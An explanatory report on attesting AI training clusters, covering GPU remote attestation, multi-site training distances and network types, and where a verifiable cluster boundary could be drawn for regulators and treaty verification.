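# What counts as one AI cluster for attestation when training spans buildings and sites

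## What is a cluster attestation, and why does it need a boundary?

A computing cluster is a group of computers that work on a shared job over a fast network. The largest ones today train artificial intelligence (AI) models and hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A cluster attestation gives an outside party hard-to-forge evidence of which chips work together and how they connect. Interest in it comes largely from people who want rules on AI that can be checked. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping track of chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

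The word "cluster" caused little confusion when all the chips were in one hall. Some large training runs now use several buildings or regions at once, so it is no longer obvious what an attestation of "the cluster" would cover.

### How many chips train one model

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units) from NVIDIA, whose H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators each and are mounted in racks. In the newest designs, the rack is effectively one machine. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Further networks connect the racks to each other.

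A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and a training run sets them by repeating one step many times. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error. They then work backwards to find how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would change the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The simplest update is w ← w − ηg, where w is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is a small step size.

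No single accelerator can do this for a large model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 10^12 parameters needs about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model fills about 200 H100s before any working data is stored. Engineers split a copy in two ways. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so the accelerators must exchange partial results several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive groups of accelerators, and each group passes its output to the next. Data parallelism instead runs many identical copies of the model, each on a different share of the batch. Large runs usually combine all three, with tensor parallelism on the fastest links.

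Data-parallel copies have to combine their gradients. If each of N copies computes a gradient g_i from an equal share of the batch, the gradient of the whole batch is the average, (1/N)(g_1 + … + g_N). If each copy applied only its own g_i, the copies' parameters would differ after a single step, and the run would drift into N separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. So before the update the copies perform an all-reduce, which adds up the N gradients and gives every copy the total. In a common version, which passes pieces around a ring, each copy sends 2(N−1)/N times the length of the gradient, which is less than twice that length however many copies there are. In the plain form of the method, no copy starts the next step until the total arrives. This mutual dependence, or coupling, is the best physical reason for calling a set of accelerators one system, whether they are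 close together or far apart.

### How one chip attests

Remote attestation predates the AI boom. Its usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and another party relies on the result. In work on AI rules, the party that operates the hardware and makes the claim is called the prover.

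The procedure for a recent NVIDIA GPU is roughly as follows. Most of the detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design.

1. NVIDIA fuses a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it, which leads back through a chain of further certificates to NVIDIA's own root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, unchangeable code in the chip begins a sequence that checks and loads the firmware. The chip takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes: short fingerprints that change if the software changes. It then mixes the fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key.
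3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the GPU has to include this number in its report, so the prover cannot replay an old one.
4. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key. The report holds 64 measurement records, along with information that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked, fetches the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for those versions, and compares. One mismatch is enough to fail the device.

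A pass means that a genuine NVIDIA GPU, running firmware that NVIDIA recognizes, answered after the challenge was sent. This can be checked remotely, but every step depends on NVIDIA, which made the key, signed the certificate and published the reference values. Two rival states might not both accept that dependence. The design also grew out of confidential computing, where a customer wants protection from the company that hosts the machine. A prover under a treaty has the chips in its own building and perhaps years to attack them, and Baker and colleagues expect current implementations to be hackable. The attestation report also doesn't show where the GPU is or what it is connected to.

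### From one chip to many

To attest a cluster, one could repeat the procedure for every chip. The verifier would then have a list of genuine devices, but couldn't tell from it whether they were in one machine or on different continents.

Birkholz and colleagues allow for a better option, the composite device. Their example is a large network router with many slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, and a main slot collects it all and adds evidence about the overall layout. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the same idea working on a small scale. In it, a tool examines a server with eight H100s and four NVSwitches, the chips that carry traffic between the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, the tool first counts the devices, then attests the GPUs, then the switches, and finally checks that they connect in the expected configuration. The GPUs and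 the switches each get their own fresh challenge.

The last check is possible because there is an expected configuration. NVIDIA designed the board and knows what a correct one looks like.

The same approach is now being extended to the rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the links between GPUs are encrypted and a remote party checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together. Some network cards can also attest, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But these pieces do not yet form a finished system. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Part of the difficulty is binding the devices together so that one cannot relay another's answers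 or impersonate it.

Academic work on attesting larger groups, known as collective attestation, is mostly about swarms of cheap devices such as sensors and drones. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) compares 40 protocols and defines the kinds of guarantee they offer. The weaker kind, called asynchronous, requires the verdict on each device to be right at some moment during a given period. The stronger kind, called synchronous, requires all the verdicts to be right at the same moment in that period. Under the weaker guarantee, malware could move from device to device and every device would pass, even though the whole swarm was never clean at once. An operator could exploit the same gap by recabling a data center between two rounds of checks.

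Earlier researchers had defined a fuller kind of report that lists the devices and their connections, but Ahmadi and colleagues knew of no protocol that delivers it. The survey's definitions also all take a set of devices, P, as given, and none requires P to include every device. A protocol can therefore meet the strictest definition while leaving out a thousand more devices running in the next room.

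### Three claims

It helps, then, to separate three things that a prover might want to attest about a cluster.

The first claim, membership, is that specific devices belong to the cluster and that each is genuine and in a known state. The second, topology, is that these devices connect to one another through specific links, arranged in a specific way. The third, completeness, is that no other chips, links or sites belong to the cluster.

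A verifier can establish the first two claims piece by piece, since each valid signature adds a device to the map and each checked link adds a connection. Even if "the cluster" is a vague term, the verifier learns that certain chips exist and that certain cables join them. Completeness, however, is the claim that no device outside the attested list belongs to the cluster. Until someone defines what belongs to the cluster, that claim is neither true nor false, and cryptography cannot settle it.

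The problem is hardly noticeable inside a single server because the manufacturer has already settled B. The board has places for eight GPUs, and all eight have responded. But the server's network cards connect it to other equipment, and there is no manufacturer's drawing to check that equipment against.

Defining B is not enough, because a chip that the prover leaves off the list signs nothing. A verifier would see the same 60,000 valid signatures whether or not there was a 60,001st chip. Evidence that no chip is missing has to come from other sources, such as inspectors, cameras, records of chip sales or taps on cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping the cables with devices that record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything passing between a data center and the outside world. It assumes that somebody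 physically monitors the facility so that no cable bypasses the taps, and it leaves undeclared chips elsewhere out of scope. Its completeness claim therefore covers what crosses a physical boundary chosen in advance.

### Who would ask for this

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists regulators, treaty bodies and auditors as the parties who would want to confirm claims about how computing power is used. Export-control authorities and ordinary customers would too, but the five groups do not all need to confirm the same claims.

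Customers need the least from a cluster attestation, because most of their questions are about particular devices and can be answered by membership. A company that rents GPUs may want proof that the hardware is genuine before it uploads a valuable model or personal data, which is how NVIDIA presents its attestation service. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, add that the tenant may doubt whether the GPU is the type it is being billed for, whether it is the same one as yesterday, and whether it is in the promised country. (The "topology" in their title is the layout inside one chip.) They tested for all three with timing measurements that any tenant can run, and placed one rented GPU within 44 km of its claimed site.

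An export-control authority also starts from particular devices. It wants to know whether they are still where the seller said they would be, and it may also ask what they are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries if they could verify how exported chips are used. A chip that sits lawfully in an approved building but works every night on a training run somewhere else would pass a check on location and might fail a check on use.

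Regulators and treaty partners are the ones who need completeness, because a rule that applies above some amount of computing power depends on a total, and they can trust that total only as far as they can be sure nothing is missing from it. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme in which organizations declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for, and the verifier checks that the declarations are "correct and complete".

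### Two campuses

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. Two campuses 1,100 km apart each hold 60,000 H100s. Each chip can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each campus can perform about 5.9 × 10^19 and the two together about 1.2 × 10^20. They train one model with 10^12 parameters, and each training step takes 10 seconds. Each campus holds a complete copy of the model and processes half of each batch. The campuses then combine their gradients over a fiber link so that both start the next step with identical parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 2 terabytes. By the all-reduce formula, each of two participants sends data equal to the size of the full gradient, so each campus sends the other 2 terabytes in every step.

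The operator of the first campus attests its 60,000 H100s and the links among them without error, and adds that nothing else belongs to the cluster.

This claim is true if "cluster" means the campus, but it leaves out half the cluster if the word means the set of chips that train the model. Baker and colleagues use a third definition, which they admit is unconventional. They allow a cluster to be spread over many locations, provided that a single entity controls the chips. If one company controls both campuses, the claim is false by that definition too, and it would stay false if the second campus switched from training to answering chatbot queries.

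Whether the fiber link counts as external or internal depends on how the cluster is defined. Cankaya and colleagues would treat it as an exit from the data center, where a tap could be placed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers "effectively act as one", which would make the link part of the cluster's internal wiring. That expectation is one of their reasons for tracking chips rather than buildings.

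Finally, suppose a reporting rule applies to clusters at or above 10^20 operations per second. Neither campus reaches that threshold alone, but together they exceed it by almost a fifth. If the operator can choose what counts as one cluster, it can file a separate, accurate attestation for each campus and avoid having to report under the rule.

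## How far apart are the machines that train one model?

Google and OpenAI have both confirmed that they trained large models in several data centers or clusters at once, but neither has said how far apart the machines were. Distances have been published for other cases: 83 km for a commercial service in Georgia, 1,000 km for a test by NVIDIA, and about 1,100 km for two Microsoft campuses that may or may not have trained a model together. The evidence is uneven, since some is a developer's account of a finished run, some is outside reporting, and some is an announcement of what a network could do. The longest distance, 4,800 km of fiber, comes only from a calculation.

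### Runs that developers have confirmed

Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, is an early case of training across data centers. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), says the company used TPUs (its own accelerators) in several data centers, grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096 chips. Google split each copy of the model across chips within a SuperPod, where the links were fastest, and used data parallelism between SuperPods. Training was synchronous (the copies waited for each other at every step), and a single program directed the whole run.

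"Several data centers" could mean neighboring buildings, but Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI supercomputers, quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Gemini's training spanned multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) described where Google could train a model across sites. Three of its sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, were about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and a fourth was about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. They also reported that Google's software could already split a synchronous run among campuses in one region. Neither source shows that Gemini was trained at those sites, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says it is unclear how many sites were used and how far apart they were.

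Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also describes synchronous training across multiple data centers, using several pods of 8,960 chips each. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that 2 to 20 pods took part. It suspects they were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. Buildings on a campus are usually less than a kilometer apart, so the data centers in this run may have been that close together.

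OpenAI's confirmation concerns GPT-4.5. In a company video transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian explains that the computing power OpenAI needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company turned to what he calls multicluster training. His remark doesn't include locations, so the clusters could have been in two halls on one campus or in two different states.

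The best example of a training run with a known distance between sites is an experiment. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Networks built to join sites

Microsoft has made some of the boldest claims about distance for Fairwater, its design for AI campuses. The first campus is in Wisconsin, and the second, near Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), that joins the two and will eventually reach others. Microsoft doesn't give the distance there, but *Microsoft activates Fairwater AI superfactory linking Atlanta and Wisconsin*, from the news aggregator Particle News, puts it at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km), and a map gives a similar figure. The two hypothetical campuses in the earlier example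 are the same distance apart.

Microsoft says the network uses 120,000 miles of fiber, some new and some bought years ago and repurposed. The industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately, so the routes are far shorter. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 speech quoted by Lockwood that the network can carry up to 400 terabits per second.

Microsoft's executives describe two different uses of this network. Alistair Speirs, a general manager, speaks of a network of sites supporting one job. Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud, describes synchronous training, where one slow link holds up the whole job. But in Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, Guthrie describes training as a collection of different workloads, which the network lets Microsoft assign among the sites so that fewer GPUs sit idle.

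Neither account names a model that the two campuses trained together. The campuses probably could not have trained one by November 2025, when Microsoft announced the link, because the Wisconsin site was due to begin production only in 2026, according to Lockwood. Microsoft states as fact that the fiber exists, but joint training across it is still only an announced capability.

A smaller system, run by the GPU cloud company WhiteFiber, joins two data centers in Georgia that are 83 km apart. WhiteFiber (2026) reported a test in July at 111 terabits per second, with a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so the 166 km there and back takes 0.83 milliseconds, and the equipment adds very little. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the capacity had risen to 136 terabits per second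 by the commercial launch in October. The link runs over 12 strands of dark fiber, fiber that a carrier has laid but not put into use.

A link with WhiteFiber's capacity would take about 0.12 seconds to carry the 2 terabytes that each campus in the earlier example sends in every 10-second step.

There is less evidence on actual training over the link. Haim reports in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that several kinds of training ran at close to same-site speed. Haim works for DriveNets, which sold WhiteFiber the network, and doesn't say how many GPUs took part. That number matters because a link that is fast enough for a few hundred GPUs might slow down tens of thousands.

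Internet2, which operates a network for US research and education, is building a larger network for an unidentified industry member, according to Deaton's *Building hyperscale infrastructure for AI research*. The plan covers five US data centers and more than 3,400 km. The first link, finished by December 2025, carries 57.6 terabits per second over 300 km.

Meta's disclosures mostly concern buildings that are close together. Converge Digest reports that Meta once emptied five adjacent data centers to make room for a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes another cluster, with 83,000 newer GPUs in five buildings. Prometheus, in Ohio, is larger. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists it at 536,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, spread across weatherproof tents, colocation facilities and conventional buildings.

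Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network layer that joins GPUs in these buildings and says it can also link regions. Techstrong.it reports that the layer's capacity is 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions, more than a hundred times that of WhiteFiber's link. These speeds probably apply over short distances, though, because Meta (2025) uses "region" for a group of data center buildings, and Techstrong.it describes the linked data centers as adjacent.

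Google Cloud's latest claim is that it can connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites.

| System | Distance between sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Undisclosed | Developer's account of a finished run |
| Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed; Epoch AI suspects nearby buildings | Developer's account of a finished run |
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | Developer's remark about a finished run |
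| NVIDIA's two-site test | 1,000 km | Epoch AI's report of an experiment |
| Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Developer's account of the network; joint training announced as a capability |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | Operator's account of the link; supplier's training benchmarks |
| Internet2's AI network | More than 3,400 km in total, five sites | Builder's account; user unnamed |
| Prometheus | Several buildings in one region | Developer's account of the design |
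| Google's million-TPU system | Undisclosed | Announced capability |
| Epoch AI's 23 sites | 4,800 km of fiber in total | Calculation only |

### Why developers spread out

A single site is simpler to run, and developers still build very large ones. The largest in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene campus in Texas from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts.

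Developers use several sites mostly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one. Microsoft says it built the second Fairwater campus so far from the first because of land and power, and that spreading the work has become necessary. According to Epoch AI, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid in the United States takes over 55 months to process, utilities hesitate to build lines for a customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity power corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

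Smaller amounts of power are easier to find, because utilities build their grids for peaks that rarely occur. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing US grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if the data centers' operators agreed to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered, so a developer that wants much of it has to build in many places.

A company with powered buildings in two cities can also join them sooner than it can get permits for a new campus and build it. WhiteFiber hopes to bring in city and telecom facilities that already have power and fiber, according to Lagonsin. But long links can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and a fiber route through several states needs permits in each of them.

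### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a study of how far developers could take this. It deliberately chose a hard case, an ordinary synchronous training run that uses 10 gigawatts. Epoch placed imaginary data centers near 23 real gas plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connected them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Over 100 days, at 30% of their peak speed, these GPUs could do about 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times as many as the largest training run at the time.

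The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. The study then examines whether the sites could exchange gradients fast enough.

1. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more tokens to each step brings little benefit. Epoch AI puts this limit at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps.
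2. Spread over 100 days, each step lasts about 4.8 seconds. If communication may add no more than 5%, the sites have roughly a quarter of a second per step to combine their gradients.
3. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fiber.
4. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 144 terabytes. Sending it takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, for a total of about 220 milliseconds with the delay and rounding.

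So the exchange just fits. Epoch AI puts the cost of the fiber and switches at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published research. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its v3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the true limit were a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, each step would last about half a second, and the light's travel time alone would use up the 5% allowance, which would shrink to 24 milliseconds.

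Other assumptions are pessimistic. Epoch AI counts the whole exchange as lost time, although a real system can start sending gradients for some layers while still computing others. Epoch AI also leaves out methods that synchronize less often. The required 6 petabits per second is 44 times the capacity of WhiteFiber's link, but below the figure that Techstrong.it reports for pairs of Meta's regions.

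The study makes a good case that distance within a country is no physical barrier to synchronous training if batches can be very large and the developer pays for dedicated fiber. But Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, and to spread out for runs above 10 gigawatts. Training over the public internet is harder, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

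### What the sites do from day to day

In the examples so far, a training run is one job on a fixed set of chips. The runs that developers describe are messier, which makes a cluster harder to define.

The set of chips changes even within a run. During the training of Gemini 2.5, hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. Google's system continued with fewer chips, at about 97% of normal speed, until the failed group recovered. A list of participating chips could therefore be out of date within an hour. Microsoft's pooling has the same effect on a larger scale, since two campuses could share a job one week and work separately the next.

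A campus also has more than one user. Microsoft says its network of sites will support OpenAI, its own superintelligence team and its Copilot products. An attestation of everything at Fairwater Atlanta could therefore cover several developers' work but omit the Wisconsin half of a job split between the two sites.

The term "training" can cover several kinds of work. The first and usually most tightly coupled phase is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the parameters according to how well it did. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which later models train on. Microsoft lists these as separate workloads with different requirements, and Epoch AI expects reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to take much of the computing power in a 10-gigawatt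 system.

These workloads are easier to divide between sites. Suppose the first of the two hypothetical campuses updates the parameters while the second only generates attempts at tasks. The second needs an updated copy of the model from time to time and sends back its attempts, but it doesn't need to combine gradients with the first. The second campus is part of the cluster if a cluster includes everything that helps produce the model, but not if it includes only chips that exchange gradients.

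Companies use the word "cluster" inconsistently, so their usage is little help in defining it. Microsoft calls the GPUs at each Fairwater site a single cluster. Kurian spoke of several clusters within each site, and OpenAI used several clusters for one run. Google Cloud writes of taking training "beyond a single cluster" and, in the next sentence, of a million chips in "a single training cluster".

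Some of this would be easier to settle if developers published more. Google's technical reports on Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 do not list the sites or the number of chips at each. Tootoonchian did not say which clusters trained GPT-4.5. Microsoft has not said in its Fairwater announcements how often the two campuses will work on the same model, or how much data will pass between them. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size and power of data centers, but the images can't show whether two campuses are training the same model.

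## Which network links count as training interconnect?

Wiring may be a better guide to what counts as one cluster than companies' use of the word. A rule could define a cluster as all the accelerators connected by training interconnect, either directly or through other accelerators. The result would then depend on which of an AI data center's several networks count as training interconnect. Counting an additional network can merge clusters but cannot split them.

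### Scale-up: one rack, for now

The scale-up network lets accelerators share the work on a single layer of a model. In NVIDIA's systems, this network is NVLink. NVIDIA now lists 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, down from 3.6 in its launch material. That total covers both directions, so it equals 12 terabits per second each way. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives 19.2 terabits per second for the TPU 8t, the pre-training version of Google's newest chip.

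Tensor parallelism needs this speed, and so do mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so any GPU may have to send tokens to any other at short notice. Low latency matters here, and NVIDIA puts NVLink's latency at a third of off-the-shelf Ethernet's. Aubrey explains in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* that the switches also add up numbers during an all-reduce, which can cut the traffic by as much as half.

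A boundary around the scale-up network would make each 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack a separate cluster. At Google, the same rule would make each TPU 8t "superpod" of 9,600 chips (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*) one cluster. In the earlier example of two campuses, NVLink joins only the eight H100s in each server, so one campus would count as 7,500 clusters, each far below the hypothetical reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

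The unit would also change with each product generation. NVIDIA plans a system that extends NVLink across eight racks and 576 GPUs, followed by one with 1,152 GPUs.

The scale-up network is the easiest to attest because one manufacturer designs all of it, as with the eight-GPU server. In the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA extends confidential computing protections across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink.

### Scale-out: a building or campus

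The scale-out network joins racks and servers. It runs on InfiniBand or Ethernet with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write into another machine's memory without using that machine's processor. Each Rubin GPU gets 1.6 terabits per second each way, according to Aubrey, and each TPU 8t gets 400 gigabits per second, according to ITPro. Scale-out is about 7 times slower than scale-up for NVIDIA's chip and 48 times slower for Google's.

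Data-parallel copies combine their gradients over this network, and pipeline stages use it to pass on their results. The traffic comes in bursts because the accelerators tend to finish computing together and transmit at once. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes millisecond-scale spikes and notes that one slow machine can hold back the whole cluster.

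A 500-meter cable adds 2.5 microseconds of delay, and the switches add more. Microsoft gave the Fairwater buildings two stories partly to keep the cables short.

Google's Virgo network, which Google says connects 134,000 TPUs in one data center, is of this type. Lockwood calculates that Fairwater's two-level network could connect up to 131,072 GPUs without bottlenecks. Drawing the boundary here would enclose a building or a campus, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "cluster", and would make the first operator's attestation true.

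The network card is the natural device to sign evidence. NVIDIA's current card, the ConnectX-9, checks its own firmware at startup and supports attestation. It could report its state and settings, but a verifier would still have to match the reports from both ends of each cable.

### Scale-across: several campuses, or a whole fleet

Companies disagree about where scale-across begins. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* applies the term to any connection longer than 500 meters, including one between buildings on the same campus. Yawei Yin, a network engineer at Microsoft whose talk Converge Digest summarized, uses it for computing spread over campuses, metropolitan areas or longer distances. Yin's usage is better suited to a rule, because under NVIDIA's a small difference in distance could change a building's status.

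Operators usually report a long link's capacity as a total rather than per GPU. If 60,000 GPUs shared WhiteFiber's 136 terabits per second, each would have about 2.3 gigabits per second, roughly 1/700 of a Rubin GPU's scale-out bandwidth. Latency grows with distance and reaches 5.5 milliseconds one way between campuses 1,100 km apart. That is far too slow for tensor parallelism, but data-parallel copies of a model can exchange gradients at that distance because they do so only once per step.

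Bandwidth per GPU is a misleading measure of a link between sites. When two sites each hold a full copy of a model, the amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, however many chips they have. In the example, each campus sends 2 terabytes every 10 seconds, an average of 1.6 terabits per second, which equals the scale-out bandwidth of one Rubin GPU.

A link that leaves the building may have the same equipment at its ends as the links inside. NVIDIA uses the same switches and network cards for both and changes the software that controls congestion and routing. In a test between sites 10 km apart, its system achieved up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of off-the-shelf Ethernet. Whenever two devices open a connection, the network records whether they are in the same data center. The network cards could sign that record, but it would contain little information about the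 fiber between them, which another company may own.

Counting scale-across links puts the two hypothetical campuses in one cluster, which seems right because they share a training run, but it may also merge machines that have never worked on the same model. Microsoft says its network connects the Fairwater sites to earlier AI supercomputers and to the wider set of Azure data centers. If every such link counted, much of Microsoft's fleet would be one cluster.

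A rule would also have to allow for broken links. Yin showed examples of fiber damaged by bullets, rodents and excavators. If only working links counted, such damage could split one cluster into two until the fiber was repaired, so it makes more sense to count installed links whether or not they are working.

### Front-end: a way out to everything else

The front-end network brings in training data, carries management commands and connects users to the machines. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a system of eight-GPU Rubin servers that uses InfiniBand for training traffic and a separate Ethernet network for the rest. Each server connects to the Ethernet network through a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. The DPU provides up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 per GPU. In the Vera Rubin rack, four GPUs share a DPU of the same speed, so each has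 up to 200.

Front-end bandwidth is therefore an eighth of scale-out bandwidth for a Rubin GPU, but half of the scale-out figure for a TPU 8t. Specification sheets can combine the two networks into one figure. NVIDIA lists 0.45 terabytes per second of "networking bandwidth" for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions. That is 1.8 terabits per second each way, the sum of scale-out and front-end bandwidth.

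Inside a building, storage links span much the same distances as scale-out links, so signals take about as long to travel over them. The main difference in delay comes from congestion. In NVIDIA's design, the storage switches nearest the servers have two-thirds as much capacity toward the rest of the network as toward the servers, so traffic can queue when every server transmits at once.

If the cluster boundary included all front-end links, it would have no obvious limit. For example, the management part of NVIDIA's network connects to software registries and code repositories outside the cluster. A boundary that followed these connections far enough would include machines of unrelated companies that use the same services.

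The DPU could sign evidence about this network. In Astra, a recent NVIDIA design, the DPU also manages the scale-out cards and so controls all network traffic into and out of a group of GPUs. One signature could then cover the settings of both networks. But NVIDIA built Astra to protect cloud providers from their tenants, and the provider runs the software on the DPU. Under a treaty, the provider would be the prover, so the verifier would have to check that software before relying on anything it reported.

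### Purpose or capacity?

There are two ways to decide whether a link counts. A link counts under a purpose test if the operator designed or configured it to carry training traffic between accelerators. It counts under a capacity test if it could carry that traffic, whatever it carries now.

The purpose test follows coupling closely. It would exclude a fast link that an operator uses only for backups and include a slow one that two sites use to combine gradients. Some of the evidence of a link's purpose would come from software. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, can now work across several data centers and account for the network's layout, according to *NCCL Deep Dive*. Its configuration for a job could show which accelerators the operator expects to exchange results. Routing tables and the policies stored on DPUs would also help.

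All of these are settings that an operator can change quickly, though. A link could carry backups while inspectors were present and gradients after they left. The purpose test therefore needs evidence that covers the whole period, and the prover controls most of the devices that would produce that evidence.

Link capacity is harder to disguise because it depends on fibers, optical transceivers and switch ports, which inspectors can count and which take time to install. A capacity test also doesn't require the verifier to know what the operator intends. But it does require a threshold, and any threshold will include some links that never carry training traffic. The threshold may also go out of date as developers learn to train with less communication.

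### When storage could carry gradients

NVIDIA's eight-GPU design shows how much a capacity test could catch. At full size, the system has 9,216 GPUs, and its Ethernet network can carry 1,536 × 400 gigabits per second, or about 614 terabits per second. Suppose an operator builds two of these systems in neighboring halls, keeps their InfiniBand networks separate, and joins their Ethernet networks at full capacity so that both can reach the same stored data.

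If each hall holds a copy of the trillion-parameter model, each must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every step. At 614 terabits per second, this takes about 0.026 seconds if the traffic spreads evenly. Even 1% of the connection's capacity would carry the transfer in 2.6 seconds, well within a 10-second step.

The protocol doesn't separate the two uses either, since NVIDIA's storage network also uses RDMA. Google's TPU 8t can load data from storage directly into the chip's memory, as Gupta and Mugazambi describe. The halls could exchange gradients as files, with one writing them to shared storage and the other reading them. Each hall would then depend on the other's results at every step, even though no accelerator connected directly to one in the other hall.

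Under the capacity test, the two halls are one cluster from the day the operator connects them, but under the purpose test they become one only when the operator uses the storage network for training. Their status under the purpose test can therefore change overnight, even if the cables and chips stay the same.

Siman-Tov and Singh call Google's Jupiter network the front end, which provides access to storage and general-purpose computers, and say that Google also uses it to join multiple sites for very large training runs. A rule that excluded front-end networks by name would therefore leave out the links that join Google's sites, but including all of Jupiter would bring in a great deal of ordinary cloud computing.

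A verifier can monitor a link without counting it as part of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing taps on the scale-out network as a second line of defense, in addition to those at the edge of the data center. A similar tap on a storage link could provide evidence if someone began sending gradients through it, even if the definition of the cluster excluded that link.

### Reinforcement learning between two campuses

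Both tests are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. In the arrangement described earlier, one campus, the learner, updates the parameters, and the other, the sampler, generates attempts at tasks.

A fresh copy of the model is 2 terabytes, the same size as the gradient. If the learner sends one every 10 minutes, the average is about 27 gigabits per second. The sampler also sends its attempts back. If each of its 60,000 GPUs produces 2,000 tokens per second, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a large cluster serving users, the total is 120 million tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is a little under 4 gigabits per second. Traffic in both directions adds up to about 31 gigabits per second, which is around a fiftieth of what the campuses needed for combining gradients and which a single server's front-end card could handle.

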